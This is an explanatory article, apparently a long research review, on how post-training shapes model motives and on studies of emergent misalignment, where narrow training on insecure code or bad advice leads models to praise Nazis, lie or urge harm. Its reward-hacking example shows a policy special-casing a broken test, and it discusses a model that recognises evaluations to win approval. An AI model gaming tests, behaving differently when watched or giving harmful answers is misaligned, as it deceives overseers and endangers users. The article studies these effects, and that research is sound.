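# What models learn beyond their graded outputs: emergent misalignment, subliminal learning and the shaping of AI motivations

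## What does grading an output tell a model, and what does it leave open?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train the network to predict a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. In the next stage, post-training, they adjust it to answer questions, write working code or respond in the manner of a helpful assistant. They do this mostly by giving the model outputs to imitate, scoring outputs it has written, or marking one output as better than another. A graded output is one used in any of these ways, though "graded" fits imitation only loosely.

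Since early 2025, two groups of experiments have shown models acquiring tendencies that a reader could not find in the outputs that trained them. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI and worked on both, described them in an interview with Qureshi (2026). In emergent misalignment, a well-behaved model is given a little extra training on one narrow kind of bad output, such as code with security holes, and then behaves badly in settings unrelated to code. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data with no visible connection to that trait, as when a preference for owls passes through lists of numbers. Both results bear on the hope that developers can choose what a model is trying to do by choosing which outputs to reward. Whether that hope is reasonable depends first on what a training signal does to the network.

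### How developers train on outputs

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ an output, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that a model writes $y$ in reply to $x$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. Most of post-training consists of small steps along or against this direction.

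In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with target outputs and use gradient steps to make those outputs more likely. If the model gives the next target token a probability of $p$, the step raises that token's score in proportion to $1-p$ and lowers every other token's score in proportion to its own probability. The changes are therefore larger when $p$ is lower. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, describe SFT as imitation of an expert and warn that its results depend heavily on the quality of the demonstrations.

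Preference training starts from comparisons. People (or another model) look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The older recipe fits a separate reward model to these choices and then trains the language model to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, takes a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ and steps along

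$$\beta\, w\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big].$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how close the model must stay to a reference copy of itself. The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. It starts at one half, when the model and the reference are identical, and rises towards 1 if the model shifts towards the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could make the model degenerate.

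Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model write its own outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One popular version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of answers (64 in their experiments), and a reward model scores each of them. The algorithm then converts the scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$ into advantages:

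$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Every token in answer $i$ gets the same advantage. Suppose four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about $+1.73$ and each wrong one about $-0.58$. If all four earn the same score, the group contains no comparison to learn from. A variant called DAPO, which *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

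Distillation uses one model, the teacher, to train another, the student. In the simplest form, the teacher writes outputs and the student trains on them with SFT. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with two richer forms. In off-policy distillation, the teacher still writes the text, but the student has to match the teacher's whole probability distribution at each token, including the probabilities of tokens the teacher did not pick. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the teacher supplies only the probability it would have given each token the student wrote.

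LoRA limits which weights training can change, and developers can combine it with any of the methods above. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) keep an original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and train only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, giving $W_0 + BA$. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, a width they discuss for GPT-3, an addition of rank 2 has 49,152 trainable numbers, compared with about 151 million in the full matrix. Fine-tuning this way takes fewer computing resources, which is why many of the experiments on narrow training use LoRA.

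### Imitation and reinforcement side by side

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) writes the two main updates in the same notation. Written as directions of improvement, and with an advantage $A$ in place of the raw reward, they are:

$$\text{SFT:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^*)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\big]$$

$$\text{Policy gradient:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

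The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and its subscript shows where the samples come from. Both lines contain the same gradient. In SFT the output $y^*$ comes from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and always has weight 1. In RL the output comes from the model itself, and its weight can be large, small or negative. *DeepSeekMath* generalizes this comparison to a formula in which training methods differ only in the source of the data and the coefficient on the gradient. On-policy distillation fits the same pattern.

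| Method | Who writes the output | Weight on the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | A person or another model | Always 1 |
| DPO | Usually an earlier copy of the model | Positive for the preferred answer, negative for the other |
| GRPO | The model in training | The advantage, positive or negative (plus a term that holds the model near its reference) |
| On-policy distillation | The student | At each token, roughly the teacher's log-probability minus the student's |

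Jiang and colleagues show that SFT can be rewritten as a kind of RL. The SFT update is what a policy gradient would give if the model sampled its own outputs and received a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ for reproducing the target exactly and zero for anything else. The probability of sampling the target cancels the reward, leaving the plain SFT gradient. If the model has one chance in a thousand of writing the target, the implied reward is 1,000. The algebra is right, but SFT doesn't actually sample outputs from the model or grade them. *GFT* (2026), which goes through the same derivation, starts from the fact that SFT averages over the expert's data rather than the model's own samples.

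That difference has practical consequences. SFT can raise the probability of text that the model would almost never produce unaided, whereas GRPO can only strengthen or weaken what turns up in the samples. In *DeepSeekMath*, RL improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many answers but did not increase the share of questions with at least one right answer among the samples. DeepSeek's researchers read this as a sign that RL had made existing right answers more frequent and had added little ability. (This was one 7-billion-parameter model on two mathematics benchmarks, and they suspected that their simple way of sampling was partly responsible.)

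Most of the experiments on unintended traits use SFT. Askin and colleagues call it the standard setup for emergent misalignment and note that most studies of subliminal learning also train the student this way. Most of the evidence therefore concerns imitation. It bears directly on what happens when training makes a given output more likely, which every method in the table does. It bears less directly on RL, where a model has to produce a behaviour before training can reward it, and where bad samples can make the behaviour they show less likely.

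### Where the grade stops

A grade is a function $r(x,y)$ of a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, so two different computations inside the network that produce the same output from the same prompt get the same grade. DeepSeek's researchers also tried scoring each step of a written solution instead of only the final answer. This gives more information about the text, but still none about why the network produced it.

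The update, on the other hand, changes weights that the model uses for every other prompt as well. Take one small step of size $\eta$ on output $y$ with advantage $A$. To a first approximation, the log-probability of some other output $y'$ to some other prompt $x'$ then changes by

$$\eta\, A\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The grader sets $A$, but the product of the two gradients comes from the model's whole earlier training. This product measures how far the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. If it is near zero, training on code barely changes an answer about money or politics. If it is large, that answer shifts too, although no grader ever saw it.

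### Dispositions and motivations

A disposition is a standing tendency to behave in a certain way across a range of situations, including situations that training never covered. Answering politely is a disposition, and so is writing insecure code. A motivation is a disposition best explained by an outcome that the system is trying to bring about. An essay on how training selects for motives, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, uses a similar idea under the name "X-seeker": something in the system that favours whichever actions it predicts will lead to X. The essay treats this as a way of predicting behaviour, with no claim that the network contains a part shaped like a motive. (Its usage is also wider than the definition above, since it would count a bare rule such as closing every open bracket.)

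Reward hacking shows why the two notions need separate names. A model hacks the reward when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the intended task. For example, it might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. The term describes only the model's conduct. A follow-up to the essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, lists several motives that could cause it: a wish for reward as such, a wish to look successful, a mix of narrower drives, or a long-term goal that a high score happens to serve. According to the follow-up, people who see a lot of reward hacking often do not separate these motives, even though they imply different behaviour once the model is in use.

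### Two policies with the same grades

Suppose a developer trains a coding model with RL on 1,000 prompts. Each prompt asks for a short function and shows the tests it will be graded on. The model earns a reward of 1 if the function passes every test and 0 otherwise. One prompt asks for a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and its tests expect 5 from (3, 5) and 7 from (7, 2).

Policy A aims to give the user a function that does what they asked for, while policy B aims to make the tests pass. All 1,000 sets of tests are correct and thorough, and an honest solution is the easiest way to pass them, so A and B write identical code and both score 1,000 out of 1,000. Even a careful grader couldn't tell them apart by reading the outputs. More GRPO training on these prompts wouldn't separate them either, because GRPO compares the scores within each group of answers. Every answer scores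 1, so the reward doesn't push the weights in any direction.

Now suppose a user mistypes a test, so that it passes only if the function returns 4 for the inputs (4, 9). Policy A writes the correct function, fails the test and points out the mistake. Policy B adds a line that returns 4 for those inputs.

Suppose an evaluator gives A and B even odds before trying this prompt, and expects A to report the error 95% of the time and B 20% of the time. If the model reports the error, the probability of A rises to about 83%. The same result on more prompts of this sort would strengthen the evidence, but it would still fall short of proof for at least two reasons. The model might be following a habit it picked up from pretraining text in which programmers point out broken tests, without aiming at any outcome. Or it might have a third policy, which is to seek the approval of whoever is checking, and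 be able to recognise an evaluation. It would then report the error in the evaluation as often as A does, so recognisable tests would not count against this policy, however many the evaluator ran.

The example is a favourable case for the developer because the tests were sound. If the broken test had appeared in training, the grades would have favoured B. If one of four answers special-cased the test, it would get the $+1.73$ from the earlier calculation, and the three honest answers would get $-0.58$ each. The behavioral selection essay makes the general point that when rewards are flawed, the motives the developer intended no longer score best.

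When several motives score equally well, something other than the grades must determine which one the model learns. The essay calls this the implicit prior and compares training to Bayesian updating, with grades as the evidence. Pretraining supplies much of the prior, and a tendency of networks towards simpler solutions may also contribute. Nobody has measured well how strong each influence is.

Researchers disagree about whether a model is likely to want reward itself. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward "chisels" patterns of computation into the network, so a system rewarded for picking up rubbish acquires routines for finding and collecting rubbish, not a desire for reward. The behavioral selection essay accepts this account but still counts reward-seeking among the motives that training can favour, since a model that sought reward would score very well. The first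 argument seems right that a model trained with reward need not want it, but it does not show that reward-seeking never develops, which is a question for experiment. On either view, more than one motive could produce high scores.

The question about grading has two parts. Does training on outputs change a model's motivations, or only its habits of answering? If it does change the motivations, can the person who sets the grades predict and choose the change? One could coherently hold that grading alters what models are trying to do, but in directions that the developer neither predicts nor chooses.

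## What happens when a model is trained on one narrow kind of bad output?

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported the first case of emergent misalignment in February 2025, in OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes their training set as 6,000 requests for help with Python, each followed by code with a security hole. The user never asks for insecure code and the assistant never warns about it, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the original paper. In one example reproduced in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), a user asks for a function that copies a file under a new name. The assistant's code does this, but also lets anyone on the machine read, change or run the copy. A competent programmer would spot the fault, but the example has nothing to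 do with money, politics or violence.

The researchers used ordinary SFT, then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would wish for. Most answers were unremarkable, but some praised Nazis or lied about factual questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) also mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves or called for the eradication of humanity.

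A second language model scored the answers. In the usual procedure, GPT-4o gives each answer separate scores from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50, so garbled text doesn't count. The version in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) also discards answers that consist of irrelevant code and counts refusals as aligned.

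*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) puts the original rates at 20% on eight free-form questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The original researchers picked the eight afterwards for "showcasing interesting behavior", so 6% is the fairer estimate of how the model behaved in general.

The original study also trained a control model on secure code, and it did not become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the comparison on GPT-4o, using 240 unfinished sentences instead of questions. The insecure-code model scored 2.38 points lower than the secure-code model on a ten-point alignment scale. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, finished a sentence about being betrayed with "end the friendship" after training on secure code. After training on insecure code, it described tracking the person down with a gun. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent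 Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after insecure-code training in four model families. In two of them, both GPT models, training could change all the weights, so the effect is not just a by-product of LoRA.

The secure-code control rules out the explanation that any extra training on code would cause broad misalignment. It doesn't rule out an effect from unfamiliar data. A well-trained assistant already writes mostly secure code, so SFT on more of it changes the weights relatively little, whereas insecure code is unfamiliar as well as harmful. Unfamiliar data can cause some misalignment even without harmful content. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and, separately, on odd scatological answers, and found that 5.9% and 4.5% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. These figures come from a different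 model and scoring method, so they don't show that unfamiliarity explains the original 6%, but they are close enough to raise the possibility. A better control keeps the insecure code and changes only the request. The original researchers found no broad misalignment on their tests when the user in the training data asked for the same code for educational purposes.

### Bad advice instead of bad code

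Insecure code is awkward for this research because models trained on it also tend to answer ordinary questions incoherently or in a code-like way. Turner and colleagues tried to fix this in 2025 with three text datasets: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), they used GPT-4o to generate innocuous requests and subtly harmful replies. A health question gets a plausible-sounding but dangerous answer. Typical financial advice would be to put an emergency fund into volatile assets.

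This kind of data works on much smaller models than GPT-4o. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, gives baseline rates of 9.5% to 23.5% for bad medical advice in three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using eight open-ended questions and the standard scoring rule. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. More than 95% of its answers had been aligned before. (That study used a scale from 0 to 9 and counted scores below 3.)

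*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* extends the result to eight subjects, including law, mathematics and car maintenance, by training GPT-4o on wrong answers in each. Every set of wrong answers caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtle mistakes caused slightly more than obvious ones. Subtle mistakes are also the ones a filter is most likely to miss, which makes the problem harder to prevent by filtering the data.

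The advice data are cleaner than the code, but this kind of training still makes answers worse. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on thirteen datasets, including advice and code, and measured coherence separately. Averaged over the datasets, the share of coherent answers fell in every model, by as much as 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. The drop was 23 points in Ministral-3-14B, 14 in Gemma-3-12B and about one in Gemma-4-31B. A large drop also changes what the misalignment rate measures, because the rate then covers only the questions that the model could still answer coherently.

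Emergent misalignment also occurs when the training text was written by people rather than language models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. They trained on the most downvoted answer to each question and, separately, on the most upvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too, which again suggests that part of the effect comes from a change of style or source and has little to do with the answers being bad.

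### Where the misalignment goes

Most tests change only the topic. For example, researchers train a model to give bad medical advice and then ask it for advice about money. Askin and colleagues varied the topic and the type of request separately. They crossed three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization) to get twelve combinations. Each combination has 4,100 training prompts and 400 test prompts, and every prompt has a good answer and a bad one. The researchers trained a separate model on the bad answers from each combination and tested it on all twelve. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored the responses, and the cut-offs were again 30 and 50.

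In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the misalignment spread more easily to a new topic than to a new task. A model trained on bad tutoring was much more likely to tutor badly in every subject than a model trained on bad critiques. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both let the model tell the user directly what to do. A Llama model and an OLMo model showed similar results. Some prompts also make harmful answers easier to give than others. A model can easily make a bad recommendation in response to an open question about a risky investment, but it is hard to summarize a passage of mathematics in a way that is both coherent and harmful.

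The similarity between the test questions and the training data may explain part of why models trained on bad advice score higher for misalignment than models trained on insecure code. Many of the standard test questions ask the model for advice or an opinion, which is a familiar task for a model trained on bad advice but not for one trained on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* attributes the gap to how its researchers generated the advice data, and nobody has separated the two explanations. Under either one, a higher score for medical advice than for code is weak evidence that training on bad medical advice does deeper damage.

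Askin and colleagues checked the pattern in an artificial language, where they could set the similarity of topics and tasks exactly. The language is built from "steps", and each step can be written as several different strings of tokens, much as a person can phrase one idea in several ways. A domain is a set of steps and a map of which steps can follow which. A prompt is a random walk over that map, and a task is a rule for picking the answer out of the walk. Each task has two coherent answers, called variant 1 and variant 2. In one task, variant 1 is the last step of the walk and variant 2 is the first.

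The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on all the cells, used SFT to make it answer with variant 1 everywhere, and then trained it on variant 2 in a single cell. They measured "misalignment" as the rise in variant-2 answers in the other cells. Variant 2 spread far less when the task changed, even between similar domains, but much of the spread remained when the domain changed. Neither variant is harmful or wrong, so the pattern doesn't require the model to have any notion of bad conduct. For the same reason, the experiment can't explain why insecure code should go together with a wish to harm people.

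In a version with six tasks, they also found that variant 2 spread further to other domains for tasks on which the model had been more accurate before the bad training. Part of the reason is that a hard task is harder to corrupt even in the trained cell. When the researchers divided the spread by the effect in that cell, the trend became weaker but did not disappear. They suggest that a well-learned task relies on computations shared across domains, which would give it similar gradients in each of them. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from six tasks and one tiny model, so the idea still needs testing on large models.

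Even within one kind of task, some questions bring out far more misalignment than others. Zhang and colleagues report that, after narrow training, harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100 across questions, with higher scores being safer. They tried to predict such scores from the model's activations before that training, which are the numbers inside the network as it processes each test question. They measured how strongly the activations pointed along 150 random directions and fitted a regression from these measurements to the later scores. In cross-validation, the regression explained between 20% and 50% of the variance in the scores.

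So the original model contains a good deal of information about where the damage will appear, before anyone chooses the bad data. Some of that information may just reflect subject matter, since questions about dangerous topics probably have similar representations inside the network and also leave more room for harm. At least half of the variance remains unexplained. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the original model alone determined the scores, different bad datasets would produce nearly identical scores on each question, and they don't.

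### Can the narrow lesson come without the broad one?

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a way to train a model on the bad task without making it misaligned elsewhere. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under different learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raise and lower the rate. They hoped to find a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another run but was better aligned elsewhere. The largest such difference in alignment was small and shrank as they sampled more answers, so it was probably mostly noise. In most of their comparisons, misalignment increased as the loss on the training data fell.

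Schreiber and Goldstein had more success with insecure code, because they could stop training early. They saved copies of each model during training and compared each copy with a twin trained on secure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired all of the measured skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, but was not yet significantly more misaligned than its twin. By the end of training it was clearly misaligned. A grader who checked only the code would probably not have noticed a difference between the step-8 copy and the final one. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task before the misalignment appeared.

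Misalignment was harder to avoid in models trained on bad medical advice. It appeared on the same benchmark about 39% of the way through the task, and no run could keep 90% of the skill without it. This is probably because the benchmark includes questions about harm and safety, which bad medical advice already concerns, so it partly measures the trained behaviour. Financial advice is probably closer to medical advice than to code, which would explain why different schedules did not help. On a separate test of truthfulness, only 7 of the 12 models trained on bad medical advice got worse.

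For code, at least, a model can therefore learn the narrow behaviour without the broad change, although training at the usual settings still produces the broad change if it continues for long enough. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the coding skill.

### Low rates and automated scorers

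A sceptic could argue that the effect is often too small to need much explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code reliably misaligned only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites an earlier test of nine smaller open models in which 0.68% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.07% without it. That is a roughly tenfold increase, but a user could still ask a hundred questions without getting a misaligned answer.

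These experiments also use unusually pure data, and misalignment rates usually fall when researchers mix in ordinary conversation. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on half bad advice and half normal chat. Only one was clearly misaligned, at 18%. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time even when 90% of the training mixture was insecure code, although the misalignment returned when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

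The measured misalignment rate also depends on the scorer. Gupta and colleagues rescored one fixed set of answers with different judge models and slightly different rules, such as whether a score exactly on the threshold counts. The rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Studies also calculate the rate from different totals. If a model gives 100 answers, of which 30 are incoherent and 14 are coherent and misaligned, its rate is 14% of all answers or 20% of the coherent ones. The difference between a 10% rate in one paper and a 20% rate in another may therefore come from how the answers were scored and counted.

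These problems are serious for the headline rates but matter much less when comparing a model with its control, because if the same judge applies the same rules to both, most of its quirks affect both scores equally. Domingues and colleagues built harmless controls for twelve of their thirteen datasets, using the same prompts with good answers, and models trained on them showed almost no misalignment. They also left out test items on the same subject as the training data. Kaplan first checked that two samples from an unchanged model gave a difference of zero, then trained on medical advice that was harmful to varying degrees. Harmful advice caused a far larger shift than correct advice. A judge could still be biased for or against a style that only one of the two models has picked up. That could distort a small difference, but it is an unlikely explanation for a model that starts describing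 how it would threaten someone with a gun.

A low rate can also mean that the test is missing something. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on 3,202 test items. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before training and $r'$ the rate afterwards, they report

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. A rise from 50% to 59%, for instance, gives 0.18. Averaged over the eight models, insecure code scored 0.00 on the eight standard questions but 0.18 on discrimination, and a set of wrong mathematics answers scored 0.00 on the questions but 0.31 on deception. Some of the shifts may reflect lost ability instead of changed conduct. The most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, also lost 6.7 points on ability tests, though most of the others lost less than two.

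Kaplan found that letting a model reason in writing before it answers can also hide the effect. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3.5-9B's answers looked the same as those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share of the training data reached 90%. With reasoning turned off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew.

### Has the training only worn away earlier safety training?

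Giordani accepts that the behaviour occurs but disputes the explanation. Giordani argues that the model learns nothing new. Training on insecure code instead undoes part of the instruction training that had made the model well behaved, so it behaves like the base model, the network as it was after pretraining. If so, the word "emergent" is misleading.

The evidence comes from three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-trained model, and the instruction-trained model after further training on insecure code. Giordani computed the probability each version gave to a harmful answer in which the speaker wishes to kill dangerous humans. The probability was low for the instruction-trained model, and much higher and very similar for the other two. After the words "I wish I could", the instruction-trained model favoured continuations such as "help", while the other two spread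 the probability over words that included "control" and "erase".

Giordani then compared the models' internal activations. The difference between the instruction-trained and base models' average activations on insecure code gives a direction that represents what instruction training changed. Along this direction, the insecure-code model was close to the instruction-trained model in the early layers but moved back towards the base model in the deeper layers. One of the main directions of change for insecure code also closely matched the main one for toxic conversation. If the model's restraint in both areas depends on the same internal mechanism, damage to it from training on insecure code would also affect conversation.

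Schreiber and Goldstein offer some support from a larger set of models. Models that were better aligned at first lost more alignment after training on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60), and model size did not explain this. They concede that better-aligned models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Kaplan also adopts the erosion view.

I find it hard to see how erosion could be the whole story, but since the claim is about mechanisms, the details matter.

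Measuring a third model's movement along a single line between two models can show that it has moved back towards the base model, but not whether it has also moved in a new direction. Giordani says that the study's separate comparison of training gradients is not definitive causal proof on its own. Zhang and colleagues compared narrowly trained models directly with their base models. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, the typical harmlessness scores differed significantly in all seven comparisons. The two sets of scores were correlated across questions, but the average correlation was only about 0.3. A model that had simply reverted to its base model should match it much more closely.

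Base models can also help test whether this misalignment comes from eroded safety training, since they have had little or none to lose. Schreiber and Goldstein trained several on insecure code. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base, became significantly more misaligned than counterparts trained on secure code, though each in only one of two runs. If that result holds up, erosion can't be the full explanation.

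Askin and colleagues' experiments with an artificial language give mixed evidence on whether bad training brings back habits from pretraining. They varied how much of the pretraining data used variant 2, from about a third to all of it. On the hardest task, the later spread of variant 2 to other domains roughly doubled as that share increased, from about 7% to 15%, as one would expect if old habits were returning. On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18% regardless of the share.

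Erosion of the earlier safety training is probably part of the effect, but that would not make the effect harmless. The safety training also worked by attaching signals to outputs, and a few thousand pieces of code were enough to weaken it on questions about money and violence. The erosion account mainly changes the description of what happened to the model, from gaining a harmful tendency to losing a restraint. The main rival explanation is that narrow training strengthens a harmful character the model had already learned from its pretraining text. The two accounts are similar in that both trace the bad behaviour back to pretraining.

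## Why does the model learn a broad trait instead of the narrow behaviour?

A network could in principle learn to write insecure code and keep everything else as it was. The best-known explanation of why this usually doesn't happen begins with pretraining. To predict text by millions of different people, a network has to pick up how different sorts of people carry on, so that it can continue a nurse's advice column or a troll's forum post in the right spirit. It learns fictional villains and robots the same way. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The persona selection model*, argue that the helpful assistant users talk to is one more of these characters, or personas. (Whether a persona has motivations or only habits is a separate question.)

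On this view, post-training narrows down which character the assistant is. Each training example makes the characters who would give that answer more probable. Somebody who puts a security hole in a beginner's code without saying so is probably not a careful helper. They might be malicious, a saboteur or just sarcastic, and people like that tend to misbehave outside programming too.

### The argument as Bayes' rule

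Let $h$ be a hypothesis about the assistant's character, and let $D$ be the training examples, which pair prompts $x_i$ with outputs $y_i$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(h\mid D) \;\propto\; P(h)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i\mid x_i, h).$$

The prior $P(h)$ is how probable the character was before the new training. The product measures how well the character predicts the outputs. Faced with a new prompt $x'$, the model mixes the answers that the different characters would give:

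$$P(y'\mid x', D) = \sum_h P(h\mid D)\,P(y'\mid x', h).$$

The numbers in the following table are invented. The weights are relative, so only the ratios within a column matter.

| Character | Starting weight | Chance of insecure code | After 1 example | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Malicious in general | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 250 | 125 |
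| Malicious only in Python | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

After two examples, the generally malicious character has about 96% of the total weight. The character who is malicious only in Python predicts insecure code equally well, so the generally malicious one keeps 1,000 times its weight however many examples the developer adds. Evans made the same argument informally to Qureshi. An assistant that is sneaky in Python and ethical about everything else would have "a very weird personality", and the pretraining text would contain hardly anyone like it.

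Examples from outside programming can change the ratio. Suppose the generally malicious character gives an honest answer to a medical question half the time, and the Python-only character nearly always does. Ten honest medical answers then cut the ratio from 1,000 to about 1. This fits the finding that GPT-4o trained on diluted insecure code misbehaved mainly on prompts that resembled code.

The table leaves out a careless programmer who means well, although such programmers presumably wrote most of the insecure code in the pretraining text. If this character has a starting weight of 5,000 and a 20% chance of writing a security hole, the generally malicious character is about 1,900 times as probable after ten examples, because a careless programmer would make only occasional mistakes and every example contains one. But if the careless programmer's chance is 50%, the same as the malicious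 character's, carelessness stays five times as probable as malice no matter how many examples the model sees, and the model should become sloppy instead of cruel. Nobody has measured these probabilities in a real network, so it is easier to explain an experiment's result this way than to predict it.

In the full transcript of 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans suggests one reason why the probabilities might differ between models. Insecure code may affect stronger models more reliably because they are better at recognising the security flaw, and that the user neither asked for it nor knows about it. A weaker model may be unable to distinguish this code from ordinary code, in which case the examples give it little evidence about character. Evans adds that some of the variation between models remains unexplained.

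Taken literally, Bayes' rule also predicts far too much misalignment. After 6,000 examples, the helpful character should have almost no probability left, yet GPT-4o still answered most questions outside programming normally. That looks more like the character in the table's last row, which was supposed to be improbable. A defender could reply that malicious people don't misbehave at every opportunity. Evans describes a mixture in which the old helpful persona still appears much of the time and various misaligned ones appear the rest of the time. Marks and colleagues likewise expect the wording of each prompt to keep shifting the probabilities after training.

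The table also doesn't explain the order in which models learn. In the table, insecure code and malice elsewhere become more likely together, because one character produces both. But in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the models had learned most of the coding task before any broad misalignment appeared. Something other than a change of character must explain that early learning, perhaps a simple habit tied to coding prompts. Gradient training resembles Bayesian updating in some ways, but the table models only one part of the process.

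### Ninety harmless facts

The persona explanation implies that a model could learn a bad trait from harmless training data, as long as the answers point to a bad character. Evans and his colleagues tested this in work published in December 2025. As he described it to Qureshi, they wrote roughly 90 answers that Hitler might have given to innocuous biographical questions, such as what music or soup he liked, and left out his name and anything political. Many people like Wagner, and no single answer identifies Hitler, but the answers together fit only him.

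After SFT on these answers, the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and correctly named Hitler's mother. When asked about politics, it talked about reclaiming territory and expanding Germany. The researchers got a similar effect with US presidents, including early ones who appear much less often in pretraining text.

Bayes' rule shows how weak clues can add up to this. Suppose the odds against the assistant being Hitler start at a billion to one, and each fact is twice as likely if the speaker is Hitler as if the speaker is anyone else. Thirty facts then multiply the odds by $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, which makes Hitler an even bet. The other sixty settle the matter. (These numbers are invented too, and the calculation treats the facts as independent, which a person's tastes never quite are.)

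A filter that checks one example at a time would let all 90 through. Evans concedes that a person who read many of them together might guess which historical figure they describe, but this would be harder if the figure were an obscure one that the model has learned a lot about.

This is good evidence that SFT can change the identity a model adopts. It is hard to explain as the erosion of safety training, since a loss of restraint would not explain why the model gives Hitler's mother's name. It is weaker evidence about insecure code, because ninety first-person answers about one man's life nearly identify the speaker, whereas a file with the wrong permissions doesn't point to anybody. An experiment that Marks and colleagues cite lies between these cases, because its training data suggest a period instead of a person. A model trained to use archaic names for birds sometimes answered questions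 on other subjects as if it were still the nineteenth century, for instance by claiming that the United States has 38 states.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* gives another reason to doubt that erosion alone explains broad misalignment. OpenAI's researchers repeated their bad-advice training on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7% for misalignment beforehand, because of a few narrow problems such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. After training on wrong answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary model. It had no refusal training to lose, but erosion could still have affected the other post-training that made it helpful.

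### Looking for the character inside the network

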